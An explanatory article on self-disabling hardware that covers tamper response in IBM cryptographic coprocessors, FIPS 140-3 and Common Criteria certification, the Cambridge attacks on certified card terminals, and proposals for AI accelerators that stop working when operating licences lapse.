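# Self-disabling chips: tamper response, operating licences and whether an AI accelerator can be made to refuse to work

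## What it means for a chip to refuse to work

A self-disabling chip carries circuits that erase its secrets, slow it down or stop it when somebody opens it, alters it or runs it without permission. For decades, makers of security hardware have sold devices that erase their own keys. The newer idea is to build similar mechanisms into AI accelerators, chips such as data-centre GPUs that do the arithmetic for training and running large AI models.

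Interest in the idea comes largely from export control. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced accelerators to China, but export rules work at the point of sale and do little to control a chip that a smuggler has already moved through a third country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) outlines one remedy, in which the chip would need periodic permission to keep operating and would shut down or drop to reduced capacity when that permission ran out. The engineering question is whether a manufacturer can build an accelerator that stops working if someone steals or smuggles it, or if its lawful owner tampers with it to escape a rule.

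Mechanisms for disabling AI accelerators are mostly still proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and judged that off-switches and remote disablement still need research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

The main die of an AI accelerator is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic; on Nvidia's H100 it has 80 billion transistors. Beside it, stacks of high-bandwidth memory hold the numbers that make up a model. The die also has some small general-purpose processors for housekeeping, which run firmware, low-level code from the manufacturer. On or near the same circuit board, a network card passes data to other accelerators and a management controller lets operators monitor the machine. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*,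 examined these parts as possible places for enforcement logic and found that nearly all of them were candidates.

A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid must constantly carry away, and it is of little use for large-scale training without fast links to other chips. A sealed security box around a small, cool key-storage chip has to allow for far less heat and data traffic. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both cooling and interconnect among the obstacles to bringing tamper protection to AI hardware.

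### Trigger, decision, action

All these mechanisms have the same three stages. First, a trigger occurs, such as a sensor reading outside its normal range, a failed signature check or an expired licence. Logic then determines whether the event calls for a response. If it does, a circuit carries out that response.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, documents this chain in detail. Its *Alert Handler Technical Specification* lists triggers that include voltage and temperature sensors, data errors that might indicate an attack, and illegal operations on the cryptographic modules. Each trigger raises an alert, which goes first to the main processor so that software can deal with it. Because an attacker may already control that processor, or it may have hung, a separate block of hardware counts the alerts, can also time how long they go unanswered, and acts by itself if either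 figure passes a limit. *Theory of Operation*, which describes this block, gives an example with the limit set at 15 alerts. The sixteenth alert starts four phases of response, which last 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 clock cycles. The chip's builder chooses the response in each phase, which can be an urgent interrupt, a loss of privileges, the wiping of secrets or a reset.

An obvious way to defeat this is to cut the wire between the alert block and the circuit that carries out the response. To guard against that, OpenTitan's alert block sends test pulses down its wires at irregular intervals. If the pulses stop arriving for too long, that circuit responds anyway.

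The possible actions range from trivial to ruinous. The mildest is a report. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that people can investigate any that stop sending it. Tamper evidence is milder still, since the device does nothing and an inspector later finds the mark left by interference. A stronger action is to slow the chip down. Ansari cites a RAND scheme in which a GPU whose licence has lapsed drops to 1% of its performance. A harsher one is to halt the chip until somebody re-authorises it. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the life-cycle controller describes a weaker version, which disables the chip's functions only until the next power cycle.

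Zeroization comes next, and it erases keys and other secrets so that nobody can recover them. Permanent disablement comes last. OpenTitan has a state called SCRAP, which the chip records in memory that can be written only once. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes a chip in this state as "completely dead" apart from one access port. For accelerators, Petrie and Aarne also consider cruder methods, such as discharging a bank of capacitors into the circuitry.

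The fourth step is a problem for GPUs. Zeroization protects secrets, and it makes a device that only holds keys useless. But a GPU without its keys can still multiply matrices, unless its designers have made it need a key for something essential, such as decrypting its firmware. Petrie and Aarne consider that option and doubt it would stop a capable opponent, because obtaining the decrypted firmware once, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, would be enough to unlock every chip in the fleet. These limits explain the interest in destroying the accelerator outright.

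### Three ways to stop a chip

Somebody can send the chip a stop command. The chip can also have a dead man's switch, which stops it unless permission keeps arriving, or a tamper response, in which the chip detects interference and acts immediately on its own.

Intel's Anti-Theft technology for laptops had all three. An administrator could send a stolen laptop a "poison pill", which by Intel's account left it unusable until somebody reactivated it. eWeek reported that the ThinkPad version received the pill only when it reconnected to the internet. To deal with thieves who stayed offline, the hardware also had a timer. Sony told its customers that the laptop would lock if it failed to synchronise with Intel's service within a number of days that the user had chosen. The laptop could also disable itself without any message or deadline if it detected the removal of its hard disk or a run of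 failed logins.

A stop command is even weaker against accelerators. Training a model does not require the public internet, and whoever runs the data centre controls every cable into it and can discard any message. Radio commands can be blocked too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for guarding advanced models, calls for shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The shielding is meant to stop secrets leaking out, but it would also keep a command from getting in. A smuggled chip may also be in a building that nobody outside knows about.

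Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that a remote off-switch is reliable only if the chip's permission to work expires. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, starts from the same premise. This kind of dead man's switch uses operating licences, which are signed messages that each let a particular chip do a limited amount of work. An owner who blocks messages to the chip also blocks new licences, so the chip stops once it has used up its existing allowance.

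Disabling a chip by letting its licence expire is slow. A chip stolen the day after it receives a 30-day licence can run for another 29 days. A broken link to the authorizer (whoever holds the keys that sign the licences) also stops honest users' chips once their licences expire. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, long enough to repair a connection, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. Longer licences would give honest users more time for repairs but would also let stolen chips run for longer.

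A tamper response works without an outside party. Petrie and colleagues want its circuits fully separate from the rest of the device so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But it doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen accelerator without opening it. The dead man's switch does, but an attacker who can open the chip without triggering a tamper response may be able to disable the switch's counter. A design that has to withstand both kinds of thief therefore needs both mechanisms.

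### False alarms and missed attacks

A false alarm is a tamper response or a licence refusal that occurs when nothing improper has happened. A missed attack is tampering that the device fails to detect or stop. With any single sensor, a designer who reduces one must accept more of the other.

One common tamper sensor is a mesh of fine conductor in the wall of an enclosure. Disturbing the mesh changes its electrical resistance. In this example, which uses invented numbers, temperature and ageing cause readings in ordinary service to scatter around 100 ohms in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 ohm. A careful intrusion shifts the readings to around 105 ohms, with the same scatter. The device responds to any reading above a threshold.

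| Threshold | Chance that an innocent reading sets it off | Chance that a reading during an attack does not |
|---|---|---|
| 102 ohms | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 103 ohms | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 104 ohms | 0.003% | 16% |

Reducing both false alarms and missed attacks takes a better sensor, or several sensors that err independently. Waiting for repeated alerts, as in OpenTitan's example, also cuts false alarms, but it lets an attacker trigger fifteen alerts without a response. OpenTitan's engineers made the number of tolerated alerts adjustable, and at zero the hardware acts on the first one.

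How sensitive a tamper sensor should be depends on the response it triggers. A sensor with a false-alarm rate that is acceptable when each alarm leads to a phone call may be unacceptable when each alarm destroys an accelerator. OpenTitan's documentation recommends grouping alerts partly by how often they fire falsely, which lets a builder assign milder responses to the less reliable sensors. Petrie and Aarne make rare false positives a design requirement. In a cluster of many thousands of accelerators, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Licensing can also cause false alarms, for example when a cable failure makes a law-abiding company's licences expire.

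### Signatures and start-up checks

Many triggers are failed checks on a digital signature. A signature scheme uses two mathematically linked keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that the message has not changed since. The public key cannot produce signatures. A chip that only checks licences therefore needs to store no secret, an advantage Petrie stresses in the off-switch design. A forger would have to obtain the authorizer's private key instead.

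With secure boot, a chip checks at start-up that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and otherwise does not start. Old firmware also has a valid signature, so if the manufacturer introduces a licence check in version 7, an owner could avoid it by going back to version 6. Rollback protection prevents this with a one-way counter in permanent memory, which records the lowest version that the chip may load.

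Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, points out that if a released firmware version turns out to have a flaw, any chip whose counter still permits that version can keep running it indefinitely. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection, and Petrie infers that the chip already has the essential features for enforcing licences through firmware.

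In attestation, the chip reports on its own state, such as which firmware it runs and where its rollback counter stands, and signs the report with its private key. The manufacturer keeps the matching public key. The device therefore holds a secret, and anyone who extracts it can forge reports that misrepresent what the machine is doing. Server enclaves, which are protected regions inside some processors, depend on such keys, and erasing those keys is a large part of what zeroization is for.

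All of these checks run on physical circuits. Petrie and Aarne note that disturbing the supply voltage during the signature check can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware.

### Three levels of attacker

A device's tamper resistance is how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to open or alter it and make it misbehave, so calling a chip secure means little without saying who the attacker is. Ansari distinguishes three types of attacker.

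A commercial firm wants to escape a fee or a reporting duty. It works mostly through software and firmware, and only a few trusted employees can know about the tampering, since a single whistleblower or inspection could expose the firm. Ansari thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle deal with an adversary at this level.

A well-funded non-state group will attack the hardware itself on selected chips, using equipment anyone can buy. Petrie's off-switch design is meant mainly to stop a clandestine project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips.

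A state has laboratories that can edit circuits inside a finished chip, and it may have people inside the design firm or the factory. It may also decide to break a treaty openly. Tamper evidence deters an owner who fears discovery, but it would not deter a government that has stopped hiding, and Petrie and Aarne argue that only permanently disabling the chip would work in that case.

How many chips the attacker needs matters as much as who the attacker is. One compromised device may be enough to steal a model, but escaping a licence regime might mean altering thousands or millions of accelerators. Ansari holds that physical attacks do not scale to such numbers even for states, and worries more about a backdoor inserted at the factory, which would spread through a whole production run. But Petrie and Aarne write that a state acting openly might put thousands of experts on the problem and turn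 whatever they find into a routine procedure for the whole fleet. They also think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Ansari's view depends on that cost being high, so it looks premature without an estimate.

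## IBM's cryptographic coprocessors, which erase their keys when opened

IBM's cryptographic coprocessors are the best-documented commercial hardware with a tamper response. Each is a small computer on an expansion card, a type of device called a hardware security module. Banks and governments plug it into a server, where it holds cryptographic keys and does the work that needs them, such as checking the PIN a customer types into a cash machine. The keys are worth far more than the card, and a bank's own staff and the engineers who service its machines are among the people best placed to copy them.

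*Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how these devices developed. The earliest modules fed power to their key memory through switches in the lid, so lifting the lid erased the keys. Attackers could avoid the switches by cutting through the casing. Makers added photocells and tilt switches, but a dishonest service engineer could disable those on one visit and take the keys on the next. Casting the electronics in hard epoxy helped, though a patient attacker working unsupervised could still get through it.

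IBM's solution was to put a sensor in the block itself. A mid-1980s design had loops of fine wire around the device, and a later product, the 4753, had a membrane printed with conductive ink. An improved membrane went into the IBM 4758, which reached the market in August 1997. Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the card earned the world's first certificate at the highest level of FIPS 140-1, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware.

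IBM followed the 4758 with the 4764, 4765, 4767, 4768 and 4769. It lists the 4770 as the latest generation and offers it for several kinds of server, including its z16 and z17 mainframes. The basic design has lasted, and Anderson found the 4765 little changed from the 4758 apart from some bug fixes.

### Detecting an intrusion

Smith and Weingart, two of the 4758's designers, described the card in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (1998). It had a 66-megahertz processor, 4 megabytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of permanent storage. It also had 8.5 kilobytes of battery-powered memory that lost its contents in an attack. That was enough, because software could encrypt larger secrets, leave them in permanent storage and keep only the key in the 8.5 kilobytes.

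The mesh was a set of flexible sheets carrying a grid of conductors. IBM wrapped them around the electronics like gift paper and brought the connecting cable out between the folds, so the mesh had no opening for a connector. A circuit monitored the mesh for breaks, short circuits, changes in conductivity and contact between adjacent layers. IBM then embedded the package in a potting compound, a filler that sets hard.

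The conductors were non-metallic and chemically similar to the compound around them. This made them hard to find, and a solvent or tool that removed the compound was likely to damage them too. Using several layers made an attack harder still, because the attacker had to repeat an unlikely success at each layer while the outer ones might still be live.

Such a block also traps heat. The whole 4770 card draws at most about 23 watts, roughly a fiftieth of what a B200 gives off, but IBM's data sheet still requires steady airflow over the sealed module.

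An attacker could try to make the electronics malfunction without touching the mesh, by changing their temperature, supply voltage or exposure to ionising radiation. Smith and Weingart therefore added sensors for all three. The device treated too high a voltage as tampering, but too low a voltage only held the processor in reset, where it runs nothing, because voltage falls through that range whenever someone switches the computer off. Other circuits cleaned up the clock signal so that extra or missing pulses could not cause processor errors.

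The tamper response has to work even when the card is unplugged, such as in storage or after a theft. A battery on the card powers both the tamper circuit and the memory that holds the keys, so an attacker who removes it to disable the sensors also erases the keys.

### Erasing the keys in time

The 4758 kept its keys in static RAM, which holds data only while it has power. When the card detected tampering, a circuit switched the memory's power connection to ground and isolated the data, address and control lines so that no current could reach the memory through them. The rest of the card went into reset. All of this happened without the processor, which might have been off or under an attacker's control.

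The erasure has to be fast because the memory and the response circuit are both inside the box the attacker is entering. Somebody who has broken the mesh will soon be able to reach either one, and could try to keep the memory powered or disable the circuit before the keys are erased.

The 4770 erases its keys in less than a millisecond, according to IBM's (2023) security policy for the card. At an illustrative speed of one millimetre per second, a drill would move less than a thousandth of a millimetre in that time.

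Static RAM keeps its contents briefly after the power goes, and cold makes them last longer. Anderson writes that below about −20 °C they can persist for several seconds. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen they last for minutes, which could be long enough to cut into the card and remove the memory chip with its data intact. Smith and Weingart add that a cold chip can keep its data even with its power connection shorted to ground. If the card waited for the mesh to break, an attacker might therefore still recover the keys, even if the card responded promptly. Their temperature sensor starts the erasure as soon as the card falls below a set limit, while the memory is still warm enough for the erasure to work.

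Radiation can also make static RAM retain its data, so the 4758 treated a significant dose as an attack. Storing the same values for years can have a similar effect. Anderson describes a security module that had used the same master keys for so long that they had burned into the memory. When the module was powered up, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values, which was enough to recover the keys. The 4758's software accounted for this effect.

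It is hard to guarantee how long a memory chip retains data without power, because this varies even within one product line. Anderson warns that a design might pass a test with one batch of memory and fail with the same make of chip bought a year later, because the manufacturer has no reason to control retention time. Anyone who built a tamper response for an accelerator from ordinary parts would face the same problem.

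### Reset or permanent failure

Some of these conditions also arise without tampering, from a failed fan or a faulty power supply, so IBM's cards have two levels of response. What IBM calls a soft tamper event puts the card into reset until conditions return to normal, with its keys intact. A hard tamper event erases the keys and permanently disables the card. The 4770's nominal limits are as follows.

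| Condition | Reset, keys kept | Keys erased, card permanently dead |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | below 0 °C | below −38 °C |
| Heat | above 83 °C | above 90 °C |
| 5-volt supply too low | below 4.76 V | no limit |
| 5-volt supply too high | above 5.89 V | above 6.28 V |
| 3.3-volt supply or battery too high | no limit | above 4.2 V |
| Battery too low | no limit | below 2.4 V |
| Penetration of the mesh | not applicable | always |

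An unreasonably fast temperature change also counts as a hard event. A flat battery does too, because the card cannot distinguish neglect from an attempt to cut power to its sensors.

A card that loses the secrets in its erasable memory fails permanently because, according to IBM, its start-up software does not finish running without them. The hard response does not physically damage the processors.

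### What ownership involves

IBM's installation manual for the 4769 (2021) says that if tampering or an accident triggers any sensor, "there is no recovery from this situation". Much of the manual's advice is about avoiding such accidents.

Owners may store the card at 1 to 60 °C and ship it at −34 to 60 °C. IBM recommends shipping it in the original packaging, which includes foam and bags of temperature-buffering gel that the sender should first bring to room temperature. The 4770 has the same shipping limits, but its cold sensor has a tolerance of 3 degrees and may trigger at −35 °C, only one degree below the permitted minimum. Anderson notes that aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C. His group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

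IBM gave the older 4764 a narrower range, with a lowest shipping temperature of −15 °C. A change in how the cards erase their keys may have helped widen it. The 4758 removed the power and let the data fade, whereas the 4770's tamper controller overwrites its key storage with zeros or random values, a method that cold should affect less.

Changing the batteries is also risky. The 4758 had four, and IBM's *PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4801, CCIN 4758)* tells the owner to buy two replacement kits and connect a fresh battery through a spare socket before removing an old one. The 4769 has two coin cells, and its owner has to power the card through a USB cable while changing them. A loose cable or a battery inserted backwards can erase everything. For the older cards, IBM warned that removing a battery without backup power could make the adapter useless and force its replacement.

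Researchers have looked for ways to do without the battery. One is to use a physical unclonable function (PUF), a structure whose manufacturing variations yield a secret key when a circuit measures them. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) analyses enclosures in which the mesh itself is the PUF. The device derives its key from small differences in capacitance across the mesh each time it needs one. A hole in the mesh changes the capacitance and destroys the key, so no circuit has to stay powered while the device is unplugged.

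Temperature also changes the capacitance, so the device has to correct for ordinary drift without masking the effect of an attack. This is another case of the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends exploring PUFs for AI hardware to avoid the complication of batteries.

### Why IBM does not revive erased cards

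Smith and Weingart point out that a device cannot easily wait to see whether an attack succeeds before it responds. The card will therefore sometimes erase its keys in a false alarm, because of a cold night or a clumsy battery change. One would expect IBM to take such a card back, check it and load new keys.

It is difficult to check whether a card has been opened. Smith and Weingart distrusted tamper evidence because they thought a well-funded attacker could open a card, replace some of its memory chips and reassemble it so well that even trained analysts would find nothing. The only reliable proof that a card was genuine and unopened was the secret device key in its protected memory, which a false alarm destroys just as an attack does.

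The designers devised a compromise in which IBM could revive a card using a second secret that the tamper response did not erase. A determined attacker could extract that secret by taking a card apart, then use it to pass off a fake card as genuine. Revival would therefore wipe any remaining secrets, and the card's new certificate could carry a warning about its history. The product's support team decided not to offer the procedure.

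For the same reason, IBM sets up each card's keys at the factory, immediately after manufacture. If cards were shipped without keys, somebody could modify one on the way without being detected. However, the sensors are active from then on and can destroy a card during shipping or storage. IBM can accept this partly because a customer who loses a card can buy another and load the working keys from a backup. A falsely triggered accelerator would cost much more to replace, and it would be just as hard to tell an innocent unit from a skilfully altered one.

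### A sound enclosure and faulty logic

Between 2000 and 2005, Anderson and his students at the University of Cambridge tried hard to break the 4758 but never worked out how to defeat its hardware. This is good evidence that the enclosure was strong, since the group was experienced and had no stake in IBM's success. It doesn't show that the card would have withstood a state's laboratories, although IBM designed it to block what it called funded organisations. Smith and Weingart themselves wrote that no provably tamper-proof system existed.

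Clayton and Bond report in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* that they extracted keys from an IBM 4758 at Cambridge through its software interface, without opening it. IBM released corrected software in February 2002, according to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*.

The fault was in the card's banking application, which accepted combinations of legitimate commands that it should have been designed to reject. The mesh and sensors did not respond because nobody had physically tampered with the card.

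IBM built in a defence against bad software because Smith and Weingart assumed that any program an owner could replace might "behave arbitrarily badly". A separate microcontroller kept a counter that rose with each stage of the card's startup, and it locked another part of the protected memory each time. Only a full restart could reset the counter. By the time a bank's application was running, the card's own device key was no longer accessible.

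The application needed the bank's keys to do its job, so the coprocessor's hardware had to let it use them. A flaw in the application exposed the keys, and the hardware could not prevent this.

Anderson traces most of the flaws to older equipment that the 4758 had to remain compatible with, and says that most rival modules were worse. Visa also required new operations from time to time, which introduced new weaknesses across the whole fleet. Some banks eventually put other access controls around their security modules to shield them from hostile commands.

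An accelerator that enforces operating licences would have the same weakness. A perfect enclosure would keep an attacker from physically reaching the licence counter, but the chip would still have to accept licences, firmware updates and work from outside. An error in how it handled any of these could let an owner avoid the limit without tampering with the case. Such errors would become more likely as a government added rules for the chip to apply or changed them more often.

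### Protecting secrets and denying function

A thief who breaks open an IBM 4770 gets intact processors but no keys. The card will not start, but few people would have a reason to bypass that, because they would gain only a modest computer without the bank's keys.

Smith and Weingart did not rely on an erased card staying disabled. They feared that an attacker would open a card, modify it and get it running again. Their protection was that such a card could no longer prove its identity, so a bank's systems would reject it. That is enough for a device that is useful only if it can be trusted with secrets.

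Erasing an accelerator's keys would not affect its ability to do arithmetic, which is what makes it valuable. The chip could no longer sign attestation reports, so it could not pass an inspection as compliant, but an owner who didn't need it to pass could still use it to train models. Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for verifying what a fleet of accelerators has done, but want any guarantee about future use to be backed by permanent disablement.

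The record of the IBM cards is therefore encouraging about keeping a secret from somebody who holds the box. It provides little evidence about keeping that person from using the processor inside, because nobody had much to gain from trying to use it.

Encrypting an accelerator's firmware would make the accelerator depend on its keys, as the 4770 does at start-up, but a decrypted copy of the firmware could still leak. Erasure works for information that an attacker cannot get anywhere else, such as the device key that each IBM card generates internally and never releases. Firmware is harder to protect this way because the manufacturer has a copy and every accelerator of a given model can run the same firmware.

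## Payment terminals and how tamper resistance is certified

Few buyers of security hardware can test its tamper resistance by breaking into a batch of samples, so they rely on a certificate from a laboratory that has examined the device. A government that required self-disabling accelerators would probably have to do the same. There are two main ways of grading tamper resistance. FIPS 140, the US standard under which IBM's 4758 earned the top rating, lists the protective features a device must have. Under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating security products, evaluators estimate how much effort an attack would take.

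Card payment terminals are a good test of how far such certificates can be trusted. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) defeated the tamper protection of two certified models, then asked the companies and agencies involved for an explanation.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The current version of the US standard is FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A cryptographic module is any device or program that holds keys and works with them, such as IBM's cards. Laboratories rate a module from 1 to 4 in areas such as physical security and operator authentication. Its overall level is the lowest of those ratings.

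atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, and AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), a chip maker's guide for its customers, summarise the physical requirements as follows.

| Level | Physical protection | Tamper response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | None |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and seals or coatings that show tampering | None |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, and protection against probing through openings | Compulsory for removable covers and doors |
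| 4 | As Level 3, plus protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults | Compulsory for the whole enclosure |

Tamper response therefore becomes compulsory at Level 3, but only for covers and doors. A Level 3 module must also have a strong enclosure, but someone who cuts through its wall may not trigger a sensor. At Level 4 the sensors have to cover every side, as the mesh in IBM's cards does.

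The standard covers abnormal temperatures and voltages only from Level 3 up. At Level 3, the maker can either build in protection against them or submit the module to tests showing that they do not compromise its security. Level 4 requires built-in protection.

AMD says the response to tampering should include immediately erasing any unprotected secrets. Erasing secrets does not stop an accelerator from computing, so even a Level 4 certificate would not show that a chip can disable itself.

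NIST's FIPS 140-3 refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012), for its detailed requirements. The standard's scope clause warns that compliance is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure, or that its protection is enough for the owner of the information. The four levels are meant to cover anything from low-value administrative data to million-dollar transfers, and from a guarded building to a completely unprotected location, so somebody still has to decide which level a given use needs.

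Certificates also expire for reasons unrelated to the hardware. Under the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, all certificates from the previous version, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list in September 2026, although agencies could keep buying and using those modules for existing systems. Many replacements were not ready in July 2026, when FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing. It told cloud providers either to switch early to a module still awaiting approval or to keep the old one, and to record either choice as a risk.

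A module does not become easier to open when its certificate lapses, and NIST says there are few major technical changes between the two versions of the standard. The newer version is based on a 2012 text that now has a successor, which the laboratory atsec announced in *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025*. Anyone reading a certificate has to check which edition of the rules it refers to and how old that edition is.

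### Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

FIPS levels do not measure how much effort it takes to defeat a device. Two Level 3 modules can both have a strong enclosure and a switch under the lid, yet one may be far harder to open than the other. The Common Criteria grade attacks by the effort they require.

An evaluation starts from a protection profile, which sets out what a type of product must withstand. A second document, the security target, applies this to a particular product, and a laboratory tests the product against it. The laboratory looks for ways to attack the product and scores each one for attack potential, adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the device, access to the device and equipment it requires. A higher score means a more difficult attack, so the product fails if the laboratory finds a workable attack that scores below a set threshold.

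In the example below, an attacker wants to open a sealed module and attach a wire behind its mesh. The points and the pass mark of 20 are invented to show the arithmetic, and real evaluators take theirs from official tables.

| Part of the score | First attack | Points | Repeat, after somebody publishes the method | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months | 6 | One day | 1 |
| Expertise | Experienced hardware engineer | 5 | Trained technician | 2 |
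| Knowledge of the device | Confidential drawings | 6 | Published description | 0 |
| Access | Several sample devices | 3 | One device, undisturbed | 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised laboratory tools | 5 | Ordinary workshop tools | 1 |
| **Total** | | **25** | | **6** |

The module passes with a score of 25. After publication, the same attack on the same hardware scores 6, and the module would fail badly. Six of the original points came from the secrecy of some drawings, which one disgruntled employee could leak. A score therefore measures how difficult an attack is at a particular time, and it can fall without any change to the device.

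The total also depends on which attacks the evaluator thinks of. A product is only as resistant as its easiest attack allows, and the evaluator may miss that attack. Drimer and colleagues list this among the ways an evaluation can fail, along with overestimating an attack's cost and working from a poor protection profile. Anyone may propose a profile and get a laboratory to evaluate it. Drimer and colleagues found a 1999 profile for cash machines that required resistance to an attacker with "moderate attack potential" but left it to the developer to document the vulnerabilities.

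### Two certified card terminals

A PIN entry device is the keypad and card reader on a shop counter. It has to be cheap enough for any merchant to buy, and it sits where staff and sometimes customers can handle it unsupervised. The merchant chooses it from a list of models the banks have approved, but the PIN and card details passing through it belong to the customer.

Drimer and colleagues bought two Ingenico i3300s and two Dione Xtremes online for less than $20 each. Both models were in wide use in Britain and both had passed Visa's evaluation. A terminal could meet Visa's requirement in any of four ways:

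- defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal;
- the terminal would detect the insertion of a PIN-stealing bug;
- inserting such a bug would take more than ten hours;
- inserting such a bug would cost more than $25,000.

The Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation. The profile for that evaluation required a terminal to resist the addition of any PIN-tapping device, either by detecting it with high probability or by responding automatically.

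The Ingenico had a switch that detected the opening of the case, contacts under the top shell that detected the removal of the keypad panel, and a circuit board with one layer made of mesh to detect drilling. Its makers had potted the processing module and wrapped it in another mesh. The Dione had fewer defences. It could detect opening but not drilling from the back, although its processor and keypad shared a block of potting compound that made keystrokes harder to intercept.

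In both terminals, the sensors did not fully protect the line that carried data between the customer's card and the processor. The researchers connected to it from the back without setting off an alarm. With some practice, this took minutes and required tools no more specialised than a paperclip and a needle. A small circuit could then record thousands of transactions.

The line carried the PIN and card details unencrypted, and these were enough to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash in places that still accepted strips. The terminals' own cryptographic keys, which protect the banks and merchants, remained fairly safe. The team repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the tamper detection.

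Most of the sensors worked as intended. An industry insider told the researchers that the parts of a closely related product had met or exceeded best practice, but that its designers, who had put much of their effort into protecting the wrong thing, had no guidance on how each part contributed to the security of the whole.

Banks had also made the unprotected line more useful to attackers. British banks issued cards that could not encrypt a PIN, and the researchers estimated that this saved about a dollar a card over 70 million accounts. Many cards also stored an exact copy of the magnetic strip on the chip, even though Visa had recommended in 2002 that banks change one of the values so that data read from the chip could not be used to make a valid strip. A terminal designer could not have learned all this from one place. The core specifications for chip cards, their test documents and Visa's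 additions came to more than 3,600 pages, and individual banks recorded further decisions in confidential papers.

Drimer and colleagues proposed a short public document for any such system, stating which threats it must withstand and which part deals with each. An accelerator with an operating licence would need one too. The people who design its enclosure, licence counter and firmware may work for different companies, and a government may decide later what a licence permits. Each part could pass its own test while an attacker could still exploit a gap between them.

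### How the certifiers and vendors replied

The researchers sent a draft of their paper in November 2007 to Visa, APACS, Ingenico, Verifone (which by then owned the Dione line) and GCHQ, the intelligence agency that also oversees Common Criteria certification in Britain. They asked to see the evaluation reports, and asked whether the terminals would lose their certificates and the laboratories their licences.

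The researchers report that Visa never acknowledged the letter, although it downloaded the paper. Ingenico did not answer their questions, and Verifone passed responsibility to the other three bodies.

APACS replied that tampering was harder than the paper described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that banks had quickly detected the very few cases in Britain. It refused to withdraw the terminals or name the laboratory, and it denied that the evaluations had been defective. Drimer and colleagues pointed to two criminal cases then under way in which defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. The amount of fraud had no bearing on whether the terminal met its requirements, though APACS may have been right that easier frauds existed. The profile required the terminal to resist a tap, and the researchers had attached one in minutes.

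GCHQ explained that the reports behind a Common Criteria certificate must be public, but that the Ingenico terminal had no such certificate. It had been "evaluated", meaning that a licensed laboratory had tested it, but not "certified", which would have required a national body to oversee the work. APACS itself had approved the terminal, based on a secret report. In February 2008 the official list of certified products contained no PIN entry devices.

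GCHQ said it would object only if somebody falsely described a device as certified. A merchant who read "Common Criteria Evaluated" would therefore have needed to know that "evaluated" did not mean "certified", although most people use the words interchangeably. The official list of certified products also blurred the distinction, because its title was "List of evaluated products".

### Who pays for the evaluation

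Drimer and colleagues largely blame the failure on manufacturers choosing and paying the laboratories. This gives manufacturers an incentive to pick the cheapest and least demanding laboratory, so laboratories compete to be lenient. Visa and national agencies are supposed to prevent this by approving the laboratories, but the researchers knew of no case of an agency withdrawing approval. They suspected agencies feared that doing so would undermine confidence in the whole system.

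The losses from a bad evaluation fell on bank customers. In Europe, they generally lacked the legal protection against card fraud that Americans had, and banks routinely accused them of carelessness or complicity. Terminal certification made that accusation easier to sustain, and the banks' expert witnesses cited it in court. Economists call it moral hazard when the party that decides how careful to be does not bear the losses from carelessness.

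This account is persuasive about the incentives, but there is less evidence that they caused these particular failures. The researchers examined two of the more than 200 models offered in Europe, and they could not find out who had tested the Ingenico or how. They also give a competing explanation, that the requirements may have been impossible to meet. They describe another attack, which they had not built, in which a very thin circuit hidden inside the card slot would bypass every tamper sensor. They doubted that any compact, cheap terminal could stop it. The two explanations are compatible, because a laboratory faced with an impossible requirement can either fail every product or quietly pass some, and commercial pressure makes it more likely to pass some.

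As a remedy, they proposed paying people to prove evaluators wrong, with a reward of $10,000 for each vulnerability in a product evaluated at EAL3, one of the middle assurance levels, and $100,000 at the next level up. The bodies that license the laboratories would pay the rewards, so they would lose money when a laboratory was careless.

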